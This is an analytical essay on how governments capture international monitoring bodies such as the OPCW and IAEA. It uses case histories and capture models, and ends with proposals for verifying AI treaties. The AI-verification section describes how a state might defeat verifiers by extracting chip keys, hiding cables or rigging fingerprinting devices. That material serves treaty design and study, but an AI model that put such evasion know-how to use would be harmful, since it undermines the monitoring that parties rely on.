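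The British government told Parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of many members of the Executive Council. This reason for dismissing him is partly circular, because a powerful member can create a loss of confidence by announcing its own and lobbying others to agree.

The real motive for removing Bustani may have been Iraq. He was trying to send chemical weapons inspectors to Baghdad, which might have weakened the American case for war. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy of John Bolton later said that Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, had felt Bustani "had to go" particularly for this reason. That would explain the timing better than complaints about management do. But this is one official's account of another's thinking, and the US government could have had both reasons.

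Bustani's removal depended on the voting rules. In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call on him to resign. The motion failed with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where it needed only two-thirds of those who voted for or against. On April 22 the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) lists the seven as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

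Abstentions had the same effect as no votes in the Council but no effect in the conference, so a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove its head, Bustani. Immediately afterward, the session's chairman thanked him for making the OPCW "one of the foremost multilateral disarmament Organisations", according to the OPCW's account of the meeting.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* summarizes both sides' arguments. The OPCW said that the dismissal was a political decision that no employment tribunal could review, and that the Director-General was not a "staff member". Bustani said that the Chemical Weapons Convention let the conference appoint a Director-General but not dismiss one, and that "lack of confidence" was too vague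 a charge to answer.

The tribunal ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that the Convention forbids the Director-General and the inspectors to take instructions from any government, and that a fixed term protects this independence only if members cannot end it whenever they like. Members could still remove a Director-General for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body.

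The OPCW's position has some merit. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organization is more than its employee. A Director-General needs governments to open their factories and pay their dues, and may be unable to do the job without their confidence, whoever is at fault. But under the OPCW's rule, the members most worth confronting would be best able to remove him.

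The judgment came too late to change who ran the organization. *New OPCW Head Appointed* (Gordon, 2002) reports that members had chosen Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, in July 2002. Bustani had asked the tribunal to annul his removal and award damages. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the government that had organized the removal bore only its usual share of the cost.

### The leaked cable on Yukiya Amano

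Winning over the head of an agency before he takes office leaves fewer traces than dismissing him later. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, narrowly won election as head of the IAEA in July 2009. That September, before he started, he met the American ambassador in Vienna. The American mission's report of the meeting, which WikiLeaks released in late 2010, describes him as "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, from senior appointments to Iran. Amano had thanked the United States for supporting his candidacy, but had also said he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

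When the cable came out, Amano refused to discuss it but said his work on Iran was factual and objective, Fox News reported. Iran was already accusing him of bias, according to Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*.

The cable's wording is an American diplomat's summary, and diplomats like to report home that a new official is on their side. Amano also had good reason to be agreeable to a government that had just helped elect him. So the cable is good evidence that American officials expected a friendly Director General, but much weaker evidence about what he did in office.

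Yukiya Amano's record as Director General of the IAEA is mixed. The November 2011 annex on Iran's weapons work suited the US government. So did the 2015 assessment that let the Board close the matter, because by then the Obama administration wanted the nuclear deal to go ahead. Neither document shows whether Amano followed the evidence or American policy. A better test came in 2018, when President Trump abandoned the deal and accused Iran of acting in bad faith. The agency continued to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits, which it would not have done under a Director General who simply served the US government.

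The cable still did damage. As The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'* observed, it gave Iran another reason not to cooperate, which Iran could use whether or not Amano ever changed any wording to benefit Washington.

### Rafael Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, for UN Secretary-General on November 26, 2025. The day before, the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council had sent a letter inviting nominations. It repeated the Assembly's request that candidates with jobs in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. Grossi replied that he had considered it and that "the nature and responsibilities" of his position required him to continue, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for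 UN Boss* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, a Costa Rican economist who ran the UN's trade and development agency, took leave when she became a candidate in March 2026. She argued in PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) that a conflict of interest includes the access and publicity that come with a position, not only actual misuse of it.

A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. So throughout 2026, Grossi was reporting on Iran to governments that could each veto his candidacy. He sent the Council his November report a week before its ninth straw poll on the candidates.

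A former UN official, speaking anonymously to PassBlue, worried most about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. If Grossi wanted to take a hard line on a new danger there and Russia told him to back off, he would have to keep Russia's veto in mind. An acting head with no candidacy to protect might resist. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, an international lawyer, expected Grossi to pursue policies that would at least not anger the United States.

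Grossi argues that nobody else could easily have taken over negotiations with Iran, Russia and Ukraine in the middle of two wars. The former official replied that a well-run agency has qualified deputies. Sam Daws, who once worked in Kofi Annan's office, noted that the IAEA is further from the core of the UN than the trade agency is, so the request may not have applied to Grossi. He also thought Grossi had been "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

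The permanent members disagreed so sharply about Iran that no report could have pleased them all, which limits how far Grossi's candidacy could have biased his findings toward any one side. It could still have encouraged him to be vague, since vague statements offend fewer governments than clear ones. He was already in the habit of not naming attackers before his nomination, but ambition could still have been a reason, because Jiménez thinks he started planning his candidacy in early 2024.

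Iran used Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General against him. The Algemeiner's *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025) reported that Iran's ambassador told the Security Council in December 2025 that a candidate who had failed to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites could not be trusted to act without "fear of powerful states". Iran had been making the same complaint about Grossi's work at the IAEA for months, and his candidacy allowed it to offer an explanation for his conduct.

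By early December 2026 the Council had not chosen anyone, and Grossi's chances looked poor. In the ninth straw poll, on November 20, eight members supported him and six opposed him, including three permanent members, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). Ten days later he had seven in favor and eight against, with three permanent members still opposed, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports. Grynspan led with eleven votes to four, but two permanent members also opposed her. The ballots are secret, so outsiders do not know which governments opposed Grossi or whether Iran had anything to do with it. Even if he loses, he had a conflict of interest because he stood to gain the post while he was writing the reports.

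### Staff on loan and national loyalty

Governments also care about the posts below the top one. *US embassy cables* (2013), a blog's copy of another American cable from 2009, describes Amano's arrival as an opportunity to replace senior IAEA officials. The US mission complained that some of them were "burrowing in" by getting promotions or contract extensions before he took over. It wanted the United States to make finding a "desirable" deputy for nuclear safety and security a top priority. In 2002 the United States complained, among other things, that Bustani had promoted a Russian at another senior official's expense.

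The IAEA and the OPCW employ most of their staff for limited periods, and the OPCW's usual maximum is seven years. This brings in current expertise and prevents any national group from holding posts permanently. But many inspectors come from a ministry or state laboratory and will want to work there again. Their government can influence them without giving instructions, because they know it will decide whether to rehire them.

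Staff whose own governments pay them are tied more closely to those governments. The IAEA calls them cost-free experts. A government usually lends experts for work it wants done, so it can influence which problems get attention as well as who works on them. UNMOVIC put its inspectors on UN contracts for this reason.

Research on how much nationality matters comes mainly from other institutions. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008), in *The Compound Machinery of Government*, surveyed and interviewed national officials on loan to the European Commission. While the officials were there, their decisions mostly reflected their department, their professional expertise and the Commission's interests. The effect largely wore off when they went home.

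Studies of international judges, whose votes are easier to count, are less comforting. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found strong evidence that judges at the International Court of Justice favor the states that appoint them. Voeten (2008) studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found no sign of geopolitical bias, but did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favor their own government when it is a party to the case.

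Unlike judges, inspectors work in teams whose results other people check. Still, the studies suggest that a person's nationality matters less than what happens to them after the appointment. Mixing nationalities makes it harder for one country to control a team, but it doesn't protect an inspector who will need a job at home in eighteen months from pressure there. It also gives more intelligence services a team member to approach.

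### Money

Members of the IAEA and the OPCW owe annual dues, called assessed contributions, based largely on each state's national income. In the mid-2020s the IAEA's regular budget was more than 400 million euros a year, and the OPCW's was roughly a fifth of that. The United States owes about a quarter of the IAEA's budget and 22 percent of the OPCW's. The OPCW follows the UN scale, on which China's share has risen to about 20 percent, so the two rivals together now owe around two-fifths of the OPCW's dues.

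A state can cause trouble just by paying late. Under both bodies' founding treaties, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. A large contributor can therefore pay many months late, leave the body short of cash for inspections, and still vote on what the inspectors should do.

The 2002 vote to remove José Bustani as head of the OPCW shows how a government can use its funding as leverage. The United States was responsible for 20 percent of the OPCW's 60 million dollar budget that year, and half of its 12 million dollar share was still unpaid. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reports that American officials had hinted they would stop contributing if they lost the vote. An official from a country that abstained compared this to blackmail. After the United States won, a senior American official was confident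 that Washington would pay the rest "in the immediate future".

The United States had gone further with the IAEA in 1982. When the agency's general conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the United States stopped taking part in the agency's work and suspended its payments. It returned the following year after receiving assurances about Israel's position. The sums withheld mattered less than the effect on other members, who could see that a vote against Israel might lose the agency American funding and participation.

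Voluntary contributions give donors more say over particular tasks, because donors can earmark the money. When the IAEA took on monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it estimated the cost at about 9 million euros a year and at first relied heavily on donations. The governments that paid wanted the deal to work, and their money surely improved the inspections. But if a body pays for its routine work from dues and for its most sensitive investigations from donations, the donors influence which investigations happen. Opponents of an investigation can also try to block its funding. Russia and its allies tried this in 2019 with the OPCW's identification team for Syria, but other members outvoted them.

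### The end of the North Korea panel

Russia had a more effective method in the Security Council, where it could end a monitoring body by vetoing its renewal, as it did with the mechanism that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

The UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to help enforce its sanctions on North Korea. The panel's eight experts, one from each permanent member and three from other countries, could not enter North Korea. They collected information from governments, companies, shipping records and satellite images, and reported twice a year. In 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report, and the United States then held up the release of the revised version.

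Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on March 28, 2024. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members had voted for renewal, and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had come to serve Western interests and that the sanctions needed an expiry date. It also had a more immediate reason to end the panel, because the experts were looking into reports that Russia was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, which would have broken sanctions that Russia had voted for.

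The sanctions survived because they have no end date and the Council would have to vote to lift them. The Council had to renew the panel every year, so one permanent member could end the monitoring while the sanctions stayed in place. Negotiators create a similar risk when they give a treaty permanent obligations and its monitoring body a twelve-month mandate.

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, that October, covered North Korean hackers and IT workers abroad.

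States outside the Western alliances had more reason to believe the old panel, because Russia and China had voted to create it and their nationals helped write its reports. The panel could also write to any government with the Council's authority behind it. States outside the new team have no obligation to answer it, and Russia and North Korea deny its legitimacy.

The new team's members can share intelligence without giving it to a Russian colleague, and they don't have to negotiate with Moscow over what a report says about Russian weapons. The team's reports could well be more complete on North Korea's dealings with Russia than the panel's would have been. They are less likely to be complete about banks and shipping companies in the eleven members' own countries, because allies have little reason to embarrass one another.

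### Why open pressure can deter honest reporting

A veto, a dismissal or an unpaid bill is usually visible. An assurance to an ambassador or a promise of a job at home stays secret unless somebody leaks it. Budget threats often fall in between, as they did in 2002. Secret influence is more useful for slanting a particular finding, because readers discount a finding if they know about the influence. Open pressure has a broader effect. Bustani warned Mother Jones (2002) that "this problem goes beyond my own demise", and he was right in that every later head of a monitoring body could learn from what happened to him.

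A Director General who has watched a colleague lose his job doesn't need to be told to soften his findings. He may postpone a visit, ask for another round of samples or write "possible" instead of "likely", and he can easily defend each choice as scientific caution. Since nobody wrote a harsher draft, there is none to leak. Publicity helps outsiders see the pressure, but it also ensures that other officials who could lose their jobs see it.

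A long, non-renewable term would remove one source of this pressure, although Grossi's case shows that a director may also have a next job in mind. Such a term would not prevent control through money or mandates.

A threat to block a monitoring body's renewal loses its force once a government carries it out. After Russia's veto, the North Korea panel had a month left and no renewal to protect. In late April 2024, its investigators reported that debris from a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon. They might have reached the same conclusion even if renewal had still been possible.

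## What a report is worth when the monitor may be captured

A government can threaten a monitoring body's director or budget, but it can also try to buy the report it wants. In economists' models of regulation, a monitor stays honest if telling the truth is worth more to it than anything another party can afford to offer for a lie. An experiment with pollution auditors in India went a long way toward meeting that condition for small factories. Pay alone is very unlikely to meet it when a report affects a state's security, so its readers have to allow for the chance of capture. If they suspect the monitor of hostility toward the accused, they should discount its accusations heavily and its acquittals hardly at all.

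### The price of a false report

In 1986, Jean Tirole published a model of collusion inside organizations. Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal publication 1991). Their model has three parties: a monopoly firm, the agency that regulates it, and Congress, which sets the firm's payment. The firm knows whether its costs are low, and the agency sometimes finds out. Congress pays the firm less if the agency reports low costs, so the firm wants the agency to report that it found nothing.

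However, the firm can't pass on its whole gain. Both sides could be prosecuted for a cash bribe, and an official values restaurant meals less than the money spent on them. Laffont and Tirole model these losses by assuming that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. A party that gains B from a false report can therefore offer the monitor at most B/(1 + λ).

The monitor also has to consider exposure. Let e be the probability that someone exposes the false report, L what the monitor then loses, and w its reward for a truthful report. In simplified form, the monitor stays honest if

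w + eL ≥ B/(1 + λ)

Suppose B is 100, λ is 0.5, e is 0.2 and L is 200. The interested party can offer the monitor up to 100/1.5, or about 66.7. The expected penalty for lying is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the reward for telling the truth must be at least about 26.7. If the chance of exposure rises from one in five to one in three, the expected penalty rises to about 66.7 and the monitor needs no reward.

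Future jobs can be a cheaper way to influence a monitor than cash. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer promising a regulator a lucrative job later to paying a bribe, because everyone can see that the firm keeps such promises, while a bribe has to stay hidden. Later posts in their home ministries can influence inspectors in the same way.

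Threats don't fit the formula well either. A successful bribe costs the briber money, but a threat does so only if it fails and has to be carried out. A government that gets a softer report by hinting at a dismissal or a late payment may spend nothing, so B/(1 + λ) understates what a powerful state can do.

### Why pay alone fails when security is at stake

If B is 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the interested party can offer about 6,667, and the reward for honesty would have to rise to about 6,627, nearly 250 times as much as before. Better detection would not help much, because the monitor would lose only 200 even if exposure were certain. An inspector stands to lose a career and a pension, while a government that expects a report to start or prevent an invasion might value that report at many times the IAEA's annual budget.

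Very large rewards would also create a problem, since someone has to decide which reports were truthful before paying for them. Inspectors who earned a bonus for each violation they found would have a reason to invent some. If a committee decided who earned the bonus, governments would try to capture the committee.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that organizations respond to the danger of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In their model, Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so the firm gains less from a friendly agency but operates less efficiently. Treaty designers can similarly ensure that no single report triggers sanctions or war, although a report with smaller consequences also deters violators less.

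Another option is to require several signatures. If five inspectors must all agree before the body accuses anyone, and each would refuse any offer below 66.7, then buying a false accusation costs 5 × 66.7 × 1.5, or about 500. This protects against stakes five times as large as a single signature would, which is useful in ordinary cases but far too little for a stake of 10,000. It also makes a true accusation easier to stop, because a guilty state has to bribe only one of the five.

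### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Few experiments have tested remedies for capture. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules already contained safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

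These safeguards had achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

The researchers put a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

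In terms of the formula, random assignment and the central pool left plants with no future business to offer a lenient auditor, the back-checks raised e, and the bonus raised w.

Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants under the old rules exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of these plants just below the limit, when the true figure was 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

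The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came largely from the incentives and did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity, because the regulator saved these for extreme violations.

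The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have changed much without the back-checks, since auditors could simply have kept the money. Some false reporting continued even under the new rules. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in the longer run.

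### How far the experiment carries over to states

The IAEA and the OPCW already have something like the central pool, because members pay dues and the inspected state does not hire its own inspectors. But the United States supplies a quarter of the IAEA's pool, and no factory in Gujarat supplied that large a share. The factories also all wanted lenient reports about themselves, and the experiment did not deal with anyone trying to buy a false accusation against a competitor. Monitoring bodies face both kinds of pressure, and a large contributor may be the one making the accusation.

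A monitoring body could choose inspectors and laboratories by lot from a qualified list. But a state could use its right to reject inspectors until the draw produced someone it liked, unless the rules capped the number of rejections.

Back-checks are easiest in the laboratory, and the OPCW's split samples already provide them. Repeating the fieldwork is much harder. A factory's chimney can be measured again the following week, but the Douma cylinders no longer existed by the time the OPCW's second investigation might have remeasured them. It would also be hard to find back-checkers for a dispute between nuclear powers who have as little stake in the result as the engineering colleges in Gujarat had in whether a textile plant passed.

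The experiment also relied on a regulator that could close a factory. No authority has comparable power over a permanent member of the Security Council, which can veto any penalty, so a more accurate report about such a state might not change its behavior. The Gujarat rules are most promising for routine work, such as testing samples and checking declared sites, where a body does many similar checks and no single one matters much. They offer much less protection when a single report could start a war.

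### What an accusation shows

Outsiders reading a report usually don't know whether the monitor is honest, but they can estimate the chance that it has been captured. The no-capture condition gives them a rough guide, since capture is more likely when the stake is large and exposure is unlikely. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose governments think there is a 30 percent chance that a state is violating a treaty. An honest monitor would accuse 90 percent of violators and, by mistake, 5 percent of compliant states. Among 1,000 such states, it would accuse 270 of the 300 violators and 35 of the 700 compliant states. An accusation from an honest monitor therefore raises the probability of a violation from 30 percent to 270/305, or about 89 percent.

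If there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has captured the monitor, and a captured monitor accuses everyone, the monitor would on average accuse 279 of the violators and 234.5 of the compliant states. An accusation would then raise the probability that the accused state is a violator only to about 0.54.

An acquittal is as informative as before, because only an honest monitor acquits anyone in this example. It lowers the probability of a violation to about 0.04 with or without the suspicion of capture. In reality, a captured monitor might acquit some states to look fair. If it did so at random in a fifth of cases, an acquittal would leave the probability at about 0.07, which is still low.

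A suspected bias in the state's favor weakens acquittals instead of accusations. If there were a 30 percent chance that the monitor was protecting the state and would acquit it regardless, an acquittal would leave the probability of a violation at 0.14, while an accusation would still raise it to 0.89. With either bias, a finding against the monitor's suspected leaning carries the most weight. The IAEA's exposure of the Niger forgeries was convincing partly because it contradicted the agency's most powerful member.

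### Why a biased adviser can be useful

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can prefer biased advice to neutral advice. A government might be 80 percent sure that its rival is cheating on a treaty, and plan to leave unless that figure drops below one-third. A neutral monitor that clears 20 percent of violators and accuses 20 percent of compliant states can't change the government's decision, because even if it clears the rival, the probability of cheating is still 50 percent. A hostile monitor that accuses 95 percent of violators and half of all compliant states makes more false accusations, but if it clears the rival, the probability falls to 29 percent and the government stays in the treaty.

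*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies this result to foreign policy. A leader learns most when an adviser who normally favors a policy warns against it.

Bias is still harmful, especially if a leader can also consult someone else. A government's own intelligence service shares its aims but may know less than inspectors who have been inside a site. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyzes a similar choice between a loyal adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do best to stop consulting the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

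Calvert's advisers lean toward one recommendation by habit. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, instead models a mediator who chooses words to get a result and will lie if that helps. State 1 holds 60 percent of some disputed territory and doesn't know whether state 2 would fight for more. The mediator's information about this is right 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the mediator's information suggests state 2 won't fight. With the values in Kydd's illustrations, if the mediator reports this and state 1 believes it, state 1 offers half the territory and the mediator expects a 20 percent chance of war. If the mediator lies and says state 2 probably will fight, state 1 offers 58 percent and the chance of war drops to about 3 percent. A mediator who cared only about peace would therefore always say the other side will fight. State 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when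 it is true.

State 1 can believe a mediator only if the mediator would also tell it when a concession was unnecessary, and only a mediator who wants state 1 to keep territory would do that. With the same numerical values, the mediator must care about state 1's share at least 78 percent as much as state 1 does to be believed.

Kydd uses this to explain two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russia, which sympathized with Serbia, sent Viktor Chernomyrdin to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning of a NATO ground invasion, and Slobodan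 Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that the second case is less clear, because others doubt that Russia was still on Milošević's side or that the threat of invasion was what persuaded him.

Monitors who want above all to prevent a war have a similar problem. If inspectors expect an accusation to bring air strikes, they have a reason to acquit a state they believe is guilty, even if they favor neither side. Governments that know this will discount the acquittal. But unlike Kydd's mediator, inspectors can produce samples and documents. The more of this evidence other people can check, the less the inspectors' motives matter.

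### How a charge of capture weakens an honest report

Governments seldom agree on how likely it is that a monitor has been captured. The table uses the earlier example of a state with a 30 percent chance of violating the treaty and a captured monitor that accuses everyone. It shows how readers should interpret the same report, depending on how likely they think capture is.

| Suspected chance of capture before the report | Chance of a violation after an accusation | Chance of a violation after an acquittal | Chance of capture after an accusation |
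|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 77% |

After reading the report, a government that initially put the chance of capture at 5 percent should put the chance of a violation at 80 percent, while one that initially put the chance of capture at 50 percent should put the chance of a violation at 44 percent. If both support sanctions only when a violation is more likely than not, they will vote differently, even though they read the same report and neither made a mistake. They will also disagree more about the monitor than before, because the gap between their estimates of capture has grown from 45 percentage points to 62.

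An accusation can make a suspicious reader think better of the accused. Political scientists have found that some voters who already like a candidate come to like the candidate more after hearing something bad about them, and have sometimes called this irrational. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which a rational voter would react this way. The same can happen with a monitor if readers suspect that violators pay it to accuse innocent states instead. If readers put the chance of this at 50 percent, an accusation lowers their estimate of the probability that the accused state is a violator from 0.30 to 0.27.

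An accused state can therefore weaken an accusation without answering the evidence. If it persuades other governments that the chance of capture is 50 percent instead of 5, the force of the accusation falls from 0.80 to 0.44, even if the monitor is honest. Because acquittals keep their full value, the state can still quote any part of the monitor's work that helps it. Iran could call the IAEA biased and still rely on Grossi's report about cooperation at Bushehr without contradicting itself.

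More inspections by the same body do little to restore a report's credibility. If readers were sure the monitor was honest, a second independent inspection leading to the same accusation would raise the probability of a violation from 0.89 to 0.99. If they see a 30 percent chance of capture, the probability rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, because a captured monitor would have repeated the accusation anyway. The same accusation from a second body, with a separate 30 percent risk of capture, would raise it from 0.54 to 0.77. Krishna and Morgan (1999) find that a second expert is most useful when the two have opposite biases.

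A monitor can better overcome suspicion by publishing evidence that readers can test themselves. The OPCW failed to do this with the chemical levels it measured at Douma.

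## Who would build an AI verifier

States that signed an AI agreement could not publish the evidence of their compliance, because that evidence would consist of their most valuable models, code and data. If they let an AI verifier examine it in private, everyone would have to trust the verifier, so it matters who built it. Researchers have sketched how such a verifier could work. Its weakest part is its advanced chips, because nobody knows how to check a finished chip without destroying it. Nuclear specialists have used or tested several simpler devices, which are much easier to trust because both sides can take them apart.

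### One proposed system, step by step

Suppose two rival countries, Norland and Estia, agree not to train AI models on the design of biological weapons, and Norland wants to check that Estia complies. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would let Norland check this while both sides keep their secrets.

First, Norland's inspectors visit Estia's data center. They check the machines and cables against a list, and the two sides install cameras and other sensors that would reveal tampering. Inspectors learn little about the data inside the computers by walking past them, but they also have to make sure that data can leave only through connections they know about, which gets harder as transmitters shrink. Estia supplies the building and the computers, so it could hide a cable or run the forbidden training somewhere else. Whoever supplies the sensors could use them to spy. For example,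 a power meter that takes a thousand readings a second can leak data from the chips, though averages over longer periods are much safer.

Estia then trains its model, and the system produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a mathematical function computes from the data and code files involved. Changing a file even slightly gives a different string, and nobody can practically work backward from the string to the file. (If the file is easy to guess, Estia has to mix in a random number first, or Norland could run guesses through the function until one matched.) Norland receives the strings as the computers produce them, so if Estia later hands over a different file, Norland will see that the strings don't match.

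A match shows that Estia has handed over the file that someone fingerprinted, but not that Estia's chips used it. Norland therefore has to trust whatever made the fingerprints. One option is confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips that hides data even from the computer's owner and signs a record of the code that ran. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. If the chip's designer kept a copy of the key, or Estia extracted it, they could sign records of computations that never happened. The other option is to put separate devices in the network to fingerprint all traffic. Their builder could make them skip some of the traffic or secretly send Norland copies.

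Estia next sends its encrypted records to a neutral data center. A third state or an international institution would control the site, and both sides would inspect and watch it. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed, and each might keep the right to erase the computers' memory if somebody attacked the site. Machines there decrypt the records and fingerprint them again to confirm that the fingerprints match. Harack and colleagues would use confidential computing here too, so that the neutral operators couldn't read the records. But even with neutral guards, the center would then depend on the few companies that design such chips.

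Norland supplies the tests, and some must stay secret because Estia could otherwise train its model to pass them. Norland could abuse this secrecy, for example by testing whether Estia's military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. Estia can read the visible parts of the test software and refuse a suspicious test, and the two sides can limit the answers to pass or fail. But a thousand such answers can still reveal a lot. Harack and colleagues suggest testing the tests, or swapping in publicly developed material at random to see whether a secret test behaves as Norland declared. These checks would also need to be verified, and Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

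Finally, both sides receive the result, and the center deletes Estia's data. Anyone who had corrupted the center's hardware or software could keep a copy of the data or change the result. Outsiders would have trouble noticing either, because the center is designed to hide everything except the result.

Even honest builders could not remove some of the system's limits. It can't fully check computations in which the AI uses the internet, and it can test only rules that someone can express in software. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data center could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to its security problems and consider its feasibility a major open question for AI verification.

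### How two other proposals divide the work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes another arrangement, called a trusted cluster. Norland, as the verifying party, would supply, guard and operate the chips that analyze the data, because it fears a false result. Estia, as the inspected party, would control the space around the chips, because it fears a leak. Its guards could block radio signals with a metal cage, limit what data goes out over the wires, and search people for storage devices as they leave.

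This arrangement needs no neutral operator, and neither side has to trust the other's work. Somebody could bribe a guard, but Estia already runs that risk in its own data centers. The more serious weakness is that Estia has little protection against a false accusation. If Norland's chips reported a violation, other governments would have only Norland's word for it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras long before anyone has a trustworthy neutral data center. These measures would establish the chips' location but not what they are running.

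The proposals differ most on how soon the technology could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could probably get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. Both may be right, because it takes much longer to show that a device resists a hostile government than to build one.

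### The double demand on a shared instrument

The inspected party must know that a shared instrument leaks none of its secrets, and the verifying party must know that the instrument reports accurately. Nuclear specialists use "certification" for checking the first and "authentication" for checking the second. Meeting one demand can make the other harder to meet. Sealing the instrument protects the inspected party's secrets but could also hide a rigged result, and letting inspectors open it after use could expose any secrets still inside.

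The United States had to meet both demands with CargoScan, the X-ray machine it built to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory at Votkinsk under the 1987 missile treaty. The factory had stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. CargoScan could image the contents of closed missile canisters as they left by rail, and the Soviet side worried that it would reveal too much. The two governments negotiated detailed rules for its use, but in March 1990 Soviet officials moved several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The scans went ahead after the two sides settled the dispute over procedures.

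Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 on how a state without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another state was dismantling a warhead. The nonproliferation treaty bars Britain from helping Norway learn how to build a warhead, so the two teams designed an information barrier, a device that measures gamma rays from a container and shows only a green or red light. They swapped roles in a 2009 exercise, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and British specialists playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

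Joint design lets the parties agree on what a device should do, but it doesn't ensure that a particular device matches the design. A common solution is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle. But a host will not let inspectors leave with a device that has measured a real warhead, so they can never dismantle the one used for the measurement. They also have to consider who had unsupervised access to that device between its selection and the measurement.

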